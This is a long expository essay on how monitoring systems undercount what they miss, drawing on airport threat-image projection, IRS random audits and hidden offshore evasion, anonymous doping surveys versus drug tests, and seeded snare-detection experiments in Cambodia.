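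Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in 2% to 5% of pictures. Studying much rarer targets takes far more searches than laboratory volunteers will do, so Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches from a mobile game in which players inspect bags for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. Mitroff's explanation is that players notice how often each kind of item turns up and stop giving priority to the rarest. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise because players had seen so few of them.

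Professional screeners are also susceptible to the effect, but its size at a real checkpoint is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect is larger when searchers learn after every picture whether they were right, and real screeners rarely get that information. Smaller studies also reported bigger effects, which may mean that some small studies with weak results were never published. However, real threats at airports are much rarer than almost anything experimenters have tested, which could make the effect larger there.

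Low prevalence alone does not explain the 2015 test results well. The paper *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* compares the 95% miss rate of baggage screeners with laboratory miss rates of around 40%, as if they were the same kind of failure. But the one failure that ABC News described happened during a pat-down, after an alarm had alerted the screener, so better attention to X-ray images would not have helped.

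### Planting threats in real luggage

One remedy is to make threats less rare. *Threat image projection* is software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it immediately sees a message that the threat was artificial. Many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take extra training.

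Undercover investigators managed seventy tests, while projection software can insert thousands of fake threats into X-ray images and score each screener on each kind of threat. But the software tests only how well screeners read those images, while covert tests cover the whole screening process. A checkpoint could have excellent projection scores and still fail most covert tests, because a fake bomb under someone's shirt never appears in the X-ray image.

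There is reasonable laboratory evidence that planted targets also keep searchers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary pictures. Adding 50 pictures that all contained a T, with feedback after each, made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with eye tracking, students searched for two letters, and the planted pictures raised detection from 68% to about 76%. The students looked first at things that resembled the letter the experimenters had planted most often. They didn't look at more of the picture, and they were no more willing than before to call something a target.

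The improvement is encouraging but modest, and it came from students looking for letters. The experiments also planted targets very often. In the first one, every sixth picture was a plant, which raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. At that rate, airport screeners would be responding to fake weapons all day. It is not yet known whether planting targets at a rate that a busy checkpoint could tolerate makes screeners better at finding real weapons. Becker and colleagues say the system has so far been used mainly for training and monitoring. If the effect carries over from pictures to text, planted targets could also help other people who rarely see a real case, such as those who review alerts about conversations with AI systems.

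### Threats that the tester did not think of

In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students again searched for two letters, T and O, but for some of them all of the planted pictures contained the same letter. Those students became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. A good score on planted threats may therefore not mean that screeners are good at finding other kinds of threat.

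Suppose an airport tests its screeners by planting only guns and ordinary bombs, and their detection rate rises from 70% to 90%. The screeners may have improved at finding those threats but be no better at finding a device that looks like neither, and the test scores wouldn't show this. Planting threats trains screeners as well as testing them, so they can get better at detecting the planted kinds without getting better at detecting others.

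Covert testers have the same blind spot, although they can try things that the screeners have not practised on. Their results can also overstate how often real attackers would succeed, because testers who know where a checkpoint is weak will get through more often than an ordinary attacker. A miss rate of 96% therefore applies only to the objects that these testers brought, hidden in the ways that they chose. That was still far more than anyone could have learned from the seizure counts.

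An airport can improve on this by keeping some kinds of threat out of the projection software and using them only in covert tests. If screeners do much worse on the kinds they have never practised, their projection scores overestimate how well they detect threats. Some ideas for these tests can come from outsiders and from records of real attacks.

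## Tax audits and the evasion that auditors do not find

Unlike an airport tester, who has to decide which threats to carry, a tax authority can audit people at random and see how they actually evade tax. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited more than 100,000 randomly chosen taxpayers to measure evasion. Its auditors still missed nearly all evasion that involved foreign bank accounts. Researchers discovered this only because banks and account holders later revealed who owned the accounts.

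### Risk scores and random samples

For most audits, the IRS picks tax returns that it expects to be wrong, so its hit rate is high by design. Suppose a country has one million taxpayers, and its tax authority audits the 10,000 with the highest risk scores and finds evasion in 7,000 cases. The 70% hit rate shows that the scores are good at picking out evaders, but it doesn't show how many of the other 990,000 taxpayers are evaders. That number could be 5,000 or 200,000.

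If the authority audits 10,000 of the million taxpayers at random and finds evasion in 800 cases, the hit rate is only 8%, but the authority can estimate that about 80,000 taxpayers evade, give or take 5,000. This estimate assumes that auditors recognise the evasion in the cases they audit.

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pools 105,167 of these audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. The programme over-samples high earners, and weights correct for this. If the IRS picks high earners at ten times the usual rate, each counts a tenth as much in the totals. Researchers can weight samples of online content in the same way. Auditors check a return against the taxpayer's own records and reports from employers and banks. The paper counts honest mistakes as evasion too, because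 audit results don't separate them from fraud.

The auditors found that people had left out 4.0% of their true income. About half of this was income from sole proprietorships, which are businesses that one person owns directly rather than through a company. Their owners had left out 37% of their business income. The share of total income that auditors found missing was between 4% and 5% for most of the population, but only 0.6% for the top 0.01% of earners.

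### Income that someone else reports

A Danish experiment gives a reason to doubt that. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves, which let the researchers measure how audits and threats changed what people reported.

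The main finding is that people rarely evade tax on income covered by *third-party reporting*. An employer or a bank sends the tax authority the same figure that the taxpayer should declare, and a computer can compare the two for everyone, so anyone who leaves out this income is almost certain to get caught. A plumber whose customers pay in cash reports his own takings, and the authority has nothing to compare them with. According to the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for third-party-reported income and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was only about 2%, and roughly 87% of the evasion came from the self-reported 5%.

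The National Bureau of Economic Research, summarising the study in *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, reports that the researchers attribute low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. IRS estimates cited by Guyton and colleagues fit this conclusion. American taxpayers fail to report an estimated 1% of wages, 7% of interest and dividends, 19% of capital gains and income from partnerships and similar businesses, and 63% of income on which third parties report little or nothing.

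Wages and pensions make up about 90% of income for the bottom 99% of Americans. The very rich get most of their income from private businesses and capital gains, on which the IRS receives much less information. If opportunity drives evasion, the evasion rate should rise at the top, but the rate found in random audits fell almost to zero there. Either the richest taxpayers evaded less despite having more opportunity, or the auditors missed some of their evasion.

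### Inferring what examiners miss

The IRS has long known that its auditors miss some evasion, and it corrects for this with *detection-controlled estimation*, which uses the fact that some examiners find more than others on similar returns. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the method to 5,317 audits from the IRS's earlier random programme, for tax years 1982 and 1985. He knew which examiner had carried out each audit.

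Feinstein's model has two equations. One predicts how much a taxpayer evades from characteristics such as income, tax rate and whether the person runs a business or a farm, plus a random term. If the prediction is negative, the taxpayer evades nothing. The other equation predicts what fraction of the evasion the examiner finds, from none to all of it. It depends on the examiner's seniority, the complexity of the return and a separate effect for each examiner with at least 15 cases, plus its own random term. Multiplying the two gives what an audit records:

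detected evasion = actual evasion × fraction detected

An examiner who finds no evasion may have audited an honest person or missed everything, and one who finds $1,000 may have found all of the evasion or only a quarter of it. Feinstein calculated the probability of each audit result, allowing for all of these possibilities, and chose the values for his equations that made the full set of results most probable. He estimated that examiners detected about half of the evasion on average. His multiplier for 1985 was 1.96, meaning that for every dollar examiners found, they missed another 96 cents. The 90% confidence interval for the multiplier ran from about 1.6 to 2.4.

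The method's weakness is that audits reveal only the evasion that examiners detect, so common evasion that they mostly miss can look the same as rarer evasion that they mostly catch. Comparing examiners can show that one is twice as good as another, but not whether the better one finds everything or only half. Feinstein's estimates in effect use the best examiners in the data as the standard for the rest. The version the IRS uses now assumes that some examiners find everything and that the IRS assigns examiners to cases more or less at random.

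Suppose three examiners audit similar groups of taxpayers and find, on average, $900, $600 and $300 of evasion per return. If the best one finds everything, true evasion is $900 per return. The three examiners' average is $600, so the multiplier is 1.5. Suppose each taxpayer also hides another $600 that none of the three can detect. True evasion is then $1,500 and the multiplier should be 2.5, but the examiners' results haven't changed, so the method still gives 1.5. Auditing more returns with the same examiners would not correct the error.

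The method can also overestimate evasion if the examiner who finds the most is merely overzealous, because it then counts mistaken demands for tax as skill at detection. Feinstein assumed that examiners never claim to find evasion where there is none. One of his results implied, oddly, that examiners were worse at detecting false deductions than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail. He took this as a reason for caution about the absolute levels he estimated.

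Those levels had some outside support. Feinstein's estimate for individuals who filed returns in 1987 was within 2% of the IRS's own, which rested largely on a 1976 study. In that study, examiners rechecked some returns using information records that ordinary auditors did not have. The agreement makes both estimates more credible for evasion that a good examiner or such records can reveal, but both would omit any other evasion.

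This correction accounts for most of the unreported income in the IRS's estimate for 2008 to 2013. Guyton and colleagues reproduced that estimate and found that 10.7% of true income went unreported. Auditors had detected 3.8 percentage points of that, and the correction added the other 6.9 by inference.

### Evasion that no examiner finds

In 2008 the US government began a campaign against offshore tax evasion. Foreign banks handed over records of Americans' hidden accounts, and the IRS ran disclosure programmes that let people who came forward pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Guyton and colleagues used the results to identify people who had probably been evading tax and matched them to their tax returns. These people included 50,020 participants in the disclosure programmes and 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011.

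Some of these people had been randomly audited before they came forward, so their audits serve as an unplanned seeded test. Auditors had specifically checked whether the person had declared foreign accounts in 98 cases involving participants in the disclosure programmes, and flagged a problem in fewer than five. They had checked 41 of the first-time reporters in the same way and again flagged fewer than five. The detection rate was therefore at most about 4% in the first group and 10% in the second.

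These samples are small, and they understate how often auditors find hidden accounts, because someone an auditor had already caught would have declared the account then and would be less likely to appear on the lists. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% of earners are on the lists, a far higher rate than the random audits implied, and the lists include only some of the people who hid money abroad.

The IRS's targeted audits also contradict the random ones. They reached about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and auditors recommended that these people pay a total of $967 million more a year. Even if everyone who wasn't audited was honest, the group evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, compared with the random audits' estimate of less than 0.05%. Taxpayers can dispute auditors' recommendations, and some of the $967 million may not have been owed, but the auditors would have had to overstate the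 sum more than twentyfold to account for the difference.

Auditors missed more evasion in private businesses than in foreign accounts. Partnerships and companies called S corporations are *pass-through businesses*, which pay no corporate income tax. Their owners report the profits on their personal returns. An owner can evade tax by leaving his share of the profit off his return, or the business can understate its profit so that his share looks smaller. Auditors in the random programme could check for the first kind but rarely examined the business's own return, especially if the business was large. They found that owners had left out only 4.6% of pass-through income. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations for tax years 2003 and 2004, it found that the companies had left out 19.5% of their net income.

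The audits missed this evasion because they covered too little of the income. The highest earners receive about 45% of their income through such businesses, and an audit that stops at the personal return leaves that share largely unchecked.

The company audits seem to have missed evasion as well. In large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%, auditors found that only about 5% of income was missing. But some owners of such companies used "micro-captive" insurance, in which a business pays premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner controls. The business deducts the premiums from its taxable profit, and the insurer pays no income tax where it is based. The IRS later required participants to identify themselves, and an internal review found that most of the arrangements they disclosed were abusive. Participation was highest among high-income owners of large S corporations, the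 group in which the random audits had found little evasion.

Guyton and colleagues suggest why audits miss the most evasion among people with the highest incomes. Setting up a shell company costs about the same whether it hides $10,000 or $10 million, so it is worthwhile only for people with a lot to hide. The threat of frequent audits makes a shell company more attractive to these people, provided that auditors can't detect what it hides.

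### How much is missing at the top

Nobody has a random sample in which auditors could detect all of these schemes, so Guyton and colleagues estimated the missing evasion from several sources. For offshore accounts, they started with an estimate that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007. They assumed that 95% of this was hidden and that it earned a taxable 6% a year, which gives $60.3 billion of unreported income. For pass-through businesses, they assumed that 20% of business income was missing, with smaller shares for dividends, interest and capital gains, and that it was distributed in the same way as reported pass-through income. They repeated the calculation with more cautious and more aggressive assumptions. Before any detection-controlled correction, the results were:

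| Estimate | Share of the top 1%'s income that is unreported | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 2.3% | 11.4% |
| Cautious assumptions | 5.6% | 20.7% |
| Main assumptions | 9.2% | 33.0% |
| Aggressive assumptions | 14.9% | 44.2% |

The national total rises by only 11–29%, so the random audits were much more misleading about who evades than about how much people evade overall. The assumptions are uncertain, and estimates of hidden offshore income alone range from about $29 billion to $165 billion. But the main assumptions match later data fairly well. Since 2014, foreign banks have had to report Americans' accounts, and those reports suggest that the top 0.01% own about 33% of the wealth in tax havens, close to the 36% that Guyton and colleagues had assumed.

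The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticised an earlier draft. According to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021), they accepted that random audits miss a lot of evasion at the top of the income distribution but argued that the draft's estimates had an "inherent upward bias". They mainly objected that the draft's detection-controlled correction multiplied the evasion found on similar returns by the same factor, however thorough the auditor had been.

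Reck and colleagues give an example in which one auditor in ten finds all evasion and the rest find 20% of it. On average, auditors find 28%, so detected evasion is multiplied by about 3.6 to estimate the total. If two people each hide $100,000, the one with the thorough auditor appears to have hidden $360,000 and the one with the typical auditor $72,000. Over many taxpayers the estimated total is correct, but some people rank too high in the income distribution and others too low. Auten and Splinter emphasised those who rank too high. Reck and colleagues replied that the opposite error could be just as large. When they tried the critics' alternative, which uses smaller multipliers for people with larger detected evasion, estimated evasion in the top 1% fell. They conceded that their original method might overstate evasion at the very top if one ignores what even the best auditors miss, but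 objected that the critics had no empirical basis for their multipliers.

The critics had a good point about the multipliers. The 2021 version by Guyton and colleagues estimated unreported income at more than 20% of the top 1%'s true income. The 2025 version distributes the correction differently and estimates 17.1%. The estimate for the top 0.1% still varies by about 10 percentage points depending on how the correction is distributed.

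Random audits can't settle the dispute over who earned the income that auditors did not find. Iselin and Reck (2024) point out in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"* that this income makes up two thirds of estimated under-reporting. In later work, Auten and Splinter attribute about 18% of all unreported income to the top 1%, while Guyton and colleagues put the share between 21.9% and 39.4%. Reck is an author on one side of the dispute, but the evidence from offshore accounts and private businesses suggests that 18% is too low.

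### What another dollar of auditing brings in

A tax authority can measure the yield of its audits in money. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser et al., 2025) uses the IRS's internal accounts and audit logs to compare the cost of audits with the revenue they bring in. For tax years 2010 to 2014, each dollar spent on audits initially brought in an average of $2.17. For taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, it brought in $3.20, according to Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025). Audits of the rich cost more, but the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost.

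Whether to pay for more audits depends on the marginal return, which is the revenue from one more audit divided by its cost. Boning and colleagues studied this using the IRS's 40% cut in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. They found that marginal audits brought in about as much revenue as average ones, although an agency that audits the most suspicious tax returns first might expect each additional audit to find less. Marginal audits also cost less, because of economies of scale. Suppose an audit office has $1 million in fixed costs and spends another $1,000 on each of 1,000 audits. The average audit costs $2,000, but one more costs only $1,000. If every audit brings in $4,000, the average return is two to one and the marginal return is four to one.

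An audit also changes what people report in later years. The researchers followed taxpayers whom the IRS had audited at random and found that these changes brought in at least three times as much revenue as the audits themselves. Counting the later revenue, an additional dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 from people above the 90th percentile of income and $5 from people below the median. If the later revenue is exactly three times the initial amount, $9 of the $12 comes from changes in behaviour and $3 from what the auditors found. However, people whom the IRS audits because they look suspicious may react differently from people it picks at random, so the estimates may not apply to them.

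A high return on audit spending may mean that auditors are missing a lot of evasion. Guyton and colleagues cite a study of partnership audits in which each dollar spent on auditing partnerships with complex ownership brought in $20, twice as much as for simple partnerships. Yet the audit rate for pass-through businesses fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about one tax return in 2,000.

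## Drug tests in sport compared with anonymous surveys

Many drugs leave an athlete's body within days, so an athlete who can guess when the testers will come can dope and still give a clean sample. Laboratories report a banned substance or method in about 1% of samples. Researchers working for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees testing, asked athletes anonymously whether they doped. Far more than 1% said yes, although the researchers still disagree about how many of those answers to believe.

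### One adverse finding in 125 samples

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, and 0.80% produced an *adverse analytical finding*, meaning that the laboratory detected a banned substance or signs of a banned method, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The French anti-doping agency's *Activity Report 2025* (AFLD, 2026) gives WADA's figure for 2024 as 0.78%. The share was higher in 2018, at 1.42% of 344,177 samples, according to LawInSport's *WADA publishes 2018 Testing Figures Report* (2020).

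At a rate of 0.80%, one in every 125 samples produces a finding. If collecting and analysing a sample cost $500, each finding would cost $62,500.

Some adverse findings do not reflect deliberate doping, because athletes may have a medical exemption or may have taken a substance unknowingly. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, estimate that roughly 60% of adverse findings lead to sanctions. The share of samples that test positive is also lower than the share of athletes who do, since many athletes are tested more than once. In 2025 weightlifting's testers took 3,068 samples from 1,150 athletes and confirmed 24 violations, according to the sport's federation, IWF (2026). That is 0.8% of samples, but about 2% of athletes if each violation involved a different person.

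Adverse findings can rise simply because laboratories analyse more samples, without any change in doping or in the quality of testing. Findings rose by 16% between 2022 and 2023, and The Sports Examiner's *Doping violations in 2023 rose 20% over '22* quotes WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, calling the rise in violations "a positive sign that the system is catching more violators". But laboratories also analysed 12.5% more samples, so findings per sample rose by only about 3%. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. The Sports Examiner also reports that India's agency had adverse findings in 3.8% of its 2023 samples and China's in 0.2%. Indian athletes may dope more or hide it less well, or India's testers may be better at choosing whom to test.

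### How a doping athlete passes a test

Suppose a runner takes ten doses of a drug in a year, and each dose is detectable for three days. She would test positive on 30 days, so three tests on random days would catch her about 23% of the time. If she took smaller doses, each detectable for only twelve hours, the drug would be detectable for a total of five days, and three random tests would catch her about 4% of the time. If 40% of athletes doped this way, only about 0.5% of samples would be positive.

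These figures assume that the athlete doesn't know when the tests will come. But she knows the dates of her competitions, and if she stops in time, the tests there won't catch her. She could also use a substance for which no test exists, and then the timing of the tests would not matter.

Laboratories also miss some doping. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* that drug tests favour avoiding false positives over catching every case, and that low doses make the detection window very short. A seeded test could measure how often a laboratory recognises a drug in a sample, but not how many athletes had doped and made sure that no drug was left in their samples.

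### A survey in which no answer is an admission

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of surveys that athletes took on tablet computers in 2011, at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, in August and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar, in December. In a *randomised-response* survey, chance decides which question a person answers, and only that person knows which one it was.

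Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. The tablet recorded only "yes" or "no", so a "yes" could mean either that the athlete had doped or that the person they thought of was born in the first half of the year.

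The researchers could still work out the rate for the whole group. About 67.1% of birthdays fall after the 10th, so of the 1,203 athletes in Daegu, about 807 should have answered the doping question and 396 the birthday question. Half of the 396, or 198, should have said yes. The published estimate corresponds to about 550 yes answers in all. Subtracting 198 leaves 352 from the doping question, and 352 ÷ 807 is 43.6%. As a formula:

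share who doped = (share who said yes − 0.329 × 0.5) ÷ 0.671

This privacy makes the confidence interval about one and a half times as wide as it would be if all 1,203 athletes had honestly answered the doping question. The privacy is also incomplete. If 43.6% of athletes doped, about 80% of those who said yes would be dopers, so a "yes" is grounds for suspicion but not proof that the person doped.

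| | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes surveyed | 1,203 | 965 |
| Estimated share who doped in the past year (95% interval) | 43.6% (39.4–47.9%) | 57.1% (52.4–61.8%) |
| Athletes tested at the event | 440 | 670 |
| Positive tests | 2 (0.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |

More than 90% of the athletes the researchers approached took part. As a check, the researchers used the same method in the Doha survey to ask about vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements. They estimated that 70.1% of athletes used them, close to what other studies of elite athletes had found.

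Some evidence also suggests that athletes admit more when chance hides their individual answers. A study by Striegel and colleagues randomly assigned young German athletes to a direct question or a randomised one. When asked directly, 0.2% admitted doping, but the randomised method gave an estimate of 6.8%. Official tests of German athletes were positive 0.81% of the time.

WADA paid about $155,000 for the 2011 study, or roughly $70 for each athlete surveyed. The results took nearly six years to appear because WADA, the world athletics federation and the researchers spent much of that time negotiating who had the authority to publish them.

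### Hasty answers and a second survey

An athlete had to press "yes" twice to reach the questions, and some may have just kept pressing it. Estimates of doping were higher among the athletes who answered fastest. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% or more of respondents, the estimates fell to 30–31% in Daegu and 45–49% in Doha. They regard these as lower bounds, because dopers who denied doping would make the estimates too low.

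A larger challenge came from a second survey at the same two events, which Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues published eleven years later in *Hidden figures* (2022). Petróczi had also co-written the 2018 paper. Athletes read one statement about doping and four about birthdays, and each birthday statement had an even chance of being true. They reported only how many of the five were true, with "0 or 5" as a single option.

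If nobody doped, the average count should be 2, and every 10% of athletes who doped should raise it by about 0.1. The average in Daegu, counting "0 or 5" as zero, was 1.80, which would mean that minus 20% of athletes doped. Many athletes must have reported too few true statements, so the estimate depends on why they underreported.

Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked one of the three lowest options at random. In the model that best fitted the Daegu data, 32% of athletes did this and 21.2% doped (interval 9.7–32.7%). For Doha, they estimated that 10.6% doped (1.8–19.4%).

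They also suggested why the first survey's estimate might have been too high. Where many births go unrecorded, officials often enter 1 January as the date of birth. An athlete who thought of someone with that birthday would get the harmless question and answer yes. But for this alone to raise the estimate from a true rate of 21% to 43.6%, about 22% of athletes in Daegu would have had to choose such a person. Athletes from Africa and Asia made up only 31% of those who gave blood samples there, so unrecorded births probably explain only part of the difference.

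Athletes could also avoid the doping question by thinking of a different birthday. Dopers who did this would lower the estimate, but clean athletes would raise it, because half of them would then say yes. If everybody avoided the doping question, the estimate would be 50% whatever the true rate. A study of British club athletes by James and colleagues, which Petróczi and colleagues discuss, makes this a serious concern. The birthday method put past-year doping there at 55.4%, which is hard to believe for club-level athletes, while the counting method put it at 12.8%.

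Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the counting method had failed its own check, since it implied that only 8.6% of athletes in Doha took supplements, when other studies suggest about 70%. They proposed that athletes had lost count while adding up the true statements in their heads. If each true statement had only a 70–80% chance of being counted, the same answers imply that at least 36.7% doped in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha, and that 55.3% took supplements.

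The two explanations fit the three sets of answers about equally well. The 2022 model fits better in Daegu, and the 2023 model fits better for both questions in Doha. To show that a good fit proves little, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues calculated the answers 1,000 athletes would give if 55% of the athletes doped and the athletes left out a quarter of the true statements. The 2022 model fitted those answers well but estimated that only 11.2% doped.

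Each method has produced at least one result that is hard to believe. One method estimated that 55% of club athletes were doping, and the other that only 9% of elite athletes used supplements. The supplement result is a good reason to distrust the low estimates for Doha, but it does not show that the high estimates are right.

### How large the gap is

Blood samples can be used to estimate how common doping is without relying on athletes' honesty. Faiss and colleagues analysed 3,683 blood samples from athletes at the 2011 championships in Daegu and the 2013 championships in Moscow. They combined seven measurements, such as haemoglobin and the share of young red cells, into a score that doping tends to raise. They compared the actual scores with those they would expect if no athlete doped, and with those they would expect if every athlete took low doses of EPO, a hormone that increases the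 number of red blood cells. The closer the actual scores were to those expected if every athlete took EPO, the higher the estimated prevalence.

The blood estimate for endurance athletes in Daegu was 18%, with an interval of 14–22%. It covers only blood doping, and only runners and walkers at distances of 800 metres or more, who were about a third of the athletes. An overall rate far below 15% in Daegu is therefore hard to defend unless the other athletes doped much less. The first survey's 43.6% may include many hasty or evasive answers, but nobody has shown that it must be wrong. This leaves a range of roughly 15% to 45%. Doha has no comparable blood estimate, and its range is wider, from about 10% to 57%.

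Sagoe and colleagues combined 34 studies that used indirect questions and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year, with an interval of 8.9–21.1%. Most of the studies were European, and many of the participants competed below world level. In the studies that measured it, an average of 29% of participants had not followed the instructions.

Prevalence in Daegu was thus between 30 and 100 times the positive-test rate. This ratio is uncertain because there were only two positive tests. If that number was low by chance, the underlying positive rate could have been as high as 1.6%, and prevalence could have been as little as nine times that rate. In Doha, where far more tests were positive, the survey estimates are between 3 and 16 times the positive-test rate. More generally, monitoring can have a hit rate of 1% even when prevalence is 15%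 or more, if people can time their behaviour around the test.

Part of this gap arises because the survey and the tests cover different periods. The survey asked about the past 12 months, whereas a drug test often detects only use in the preceding days. A hammer thrower who took steroids in winter and stopped in spring would count as a doper in the survey, but his August sample would contain no steroids. A better laboratory test would not catch him then, but an unannounced test in January might.

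### Biological passports and targeted tests

Anti-doping agencies now do many of their tests outside competitions. The swimming federation, World Aquatics, took 76% of its 2025 samples out of competition, because athletes face less scrutiny in training than at events. In the United States, athletes in the highest-risk group must name one hour of every day when testers can find them, as *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* explains. This makes it harder for athletes to schedule doses between tests, although a drug that leaves the body overnight can still go undetected.

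The *athlete biological passport* is another way to deal with short detection windows. It compares an athlete's blood with that athlete's earlier samples and flags unusual changes. Because it tracks the effects of doping, it can raise suspicion after the drug has left the body. Cycling introduced it in 2009 and athletics adopted it in 2011. It mainly covers endurance sports. Illness and altitude can also change blood values, and athletes can take doses too small to produce a clear change.

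Faiss and colleagues expected the passport to reduce blood doping between the two championships. Their estimate of its prevalence fell from 18% to 15%, but the change was not statistically significant. The intervals allow anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about two, so the comparison doesn't show whether the passport deterred many athletes in its first two years.

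*Intelligence-led testing* uses information about athletes and their sports to decide whom to test and when. Like the tax authority's risk scores, it should raise the hit rate if it identifies dopers well, unless it also deters them. UKAD's *UK Anti-Doping concludes 2025 testing programme with over 8,400 tests conducted* reports five adverse findings from 2,151 tests (0.23%) in the last three months of 2025. This low rate could reflect successful deterrence, poor targeting or careful dopers.

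The American survey found no difference in doping between sports that the US agency considers high-risk and those it considers low-risk. The researchers suggest that heavier testing may have reduced doping in the high-risk sports to the level found in the others. The agency may equally have been wrong about which sports were risky. Repeating the same anonymous survey before and after a change in testing would help show which explanation is right. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues have called for a new survey at current international events, because the 2011 estimates cannot show whether doping has become less common since then.

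## Anti-poaching patrols and the snares they miss

A snare is a loop of wire or cord that tightens around a passing animal. It can stay in the forest for months after the poacher leaves, so rangers have far longer to find it than a drug tester has to detect a drug that leaves the body quickly. Rangers still miss most of the snares they walk past. Because the animals can't report poaching, park managers get much of their information about it from their own patrols.

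*Understanding and solving the South-East Asian snaring crisis* (2021) reports that foot patrols removed 371,056 snares from 11 protected areas between 2005 and 2019. That total doesn't show how many snares the patrols missed, or whether poaching was rising or falling.

### Snares found per kilometre

Rangers usually record their route, the time they spent and any snares, camps or poachers they came across. Managers then divide the finds by the effort. Thirty snares in 200 km of walking makes 15 per 100 km. This ratio is called *catch per unit effort*, a term from fisheries, and many parks use it as an index of poaching. Keane (2010), in *Understanding rule-breaking behaviour in conservation*, gives the formula behind it:

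C = q × N × E

C is the number of finds, N is the number of snares present, E is the effort, and q is detectability, the share of snares that one unit of effort finds. Dividing by E gives C/E = q × N, so the index, finds per unit of effort, tracks the number of snares only while q stays constant. Fisheries scientists have long doubted that it does. Keane quotes two of them, Hilborn and Walters, who wrote that it is "almost impossible for this relationship to be true".

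One difficulty is deciding what counts as patrol effort. Different parks measure it in days, kilometres, hours or area covered. A study in Zambia sorted scouts' activities into 12 categories and counted only five as patrolling. If a park counts the walk to camp as patrolling, moving the camp further away will increase its recorded effort and lower its index.

*Encounter data in resource management and ecology*, by Keane, Jones and Milner-Gulland, points out that patrol records also depend on how rule-breakers and rangers behave. Rangers go where they expect to find snares, so if poaching halves but they keep finding the remaining hotspots, an index based on their records can stay high. The index can also fall faster than poaching does if poachers learn the patrols' habits, or if rangers avoid dangerous areas or ignore relatives' snares. Terrain and weather affect detection too. *Improving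 Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024), a study of patrol planning in Northeast China, cites experts who say that snares are easier to find where the slope of the ground varies more.

### Searching for planted snares

Two experiments in Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia measured detection directly, using the kind of seeded test that investigators use at airports. In the first, reported in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018), teams that included local people, some with hunting experience, set 115 harmless string snares in 22 plots of one square kilometre (a line of snares along a fence counted as one). Two other teams then searched each plot separately, each choosing its own route and walking about 2 km.

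The first search found 21 of the 115 snares and the second found 25, an average of 20%. Both searches found 11 of the same snares, so together they found 35. If the two searches had been independent, they would have had only about five in common.

Ecologists often use this kind of overlap to estimate how much a search missed. The second team found 11 of the first team's 21 snares, so its detection probability seems to be about 52%, and its 25 finds then suggest a total of 48 snares. The true number was 115. O'Kelly and colleagues' own overlap-based model put detection at 48%. As a possible explanation, they suggest that the teams had similar ideas about where to set snares and where to look for them. As with tax examiners, comparing searchers with each other doesn't reveal what all of them overlook.

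Teams found 26% of the snares in evergreen forest but only 15% in more open mixed forest. The researchers had expected the opposite. They think difficult terrain in the evergreen forest may have forced the people setting snares and the teams searching for them onto the same paths. If a park moved its patrols from mixed to evergreen forest, its index could rise by about 70% with no increase in snares.

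Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale (2020), in *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability*, ran a larger test in 2017. Local guides set 886 snares in plots of a quarter of a square kilometre, and teams of three searched each plot three times, for between 15 and 90 minutes at a time. They made 535 detections out of 2,661 chances, again 20%. The team's model gives these detection probabilities for a first search:

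| Time spent searching a plot | Chance of finding a given snare |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 8% |
| 60 minutes | about 20% |
| 90 minutes | about 30% |
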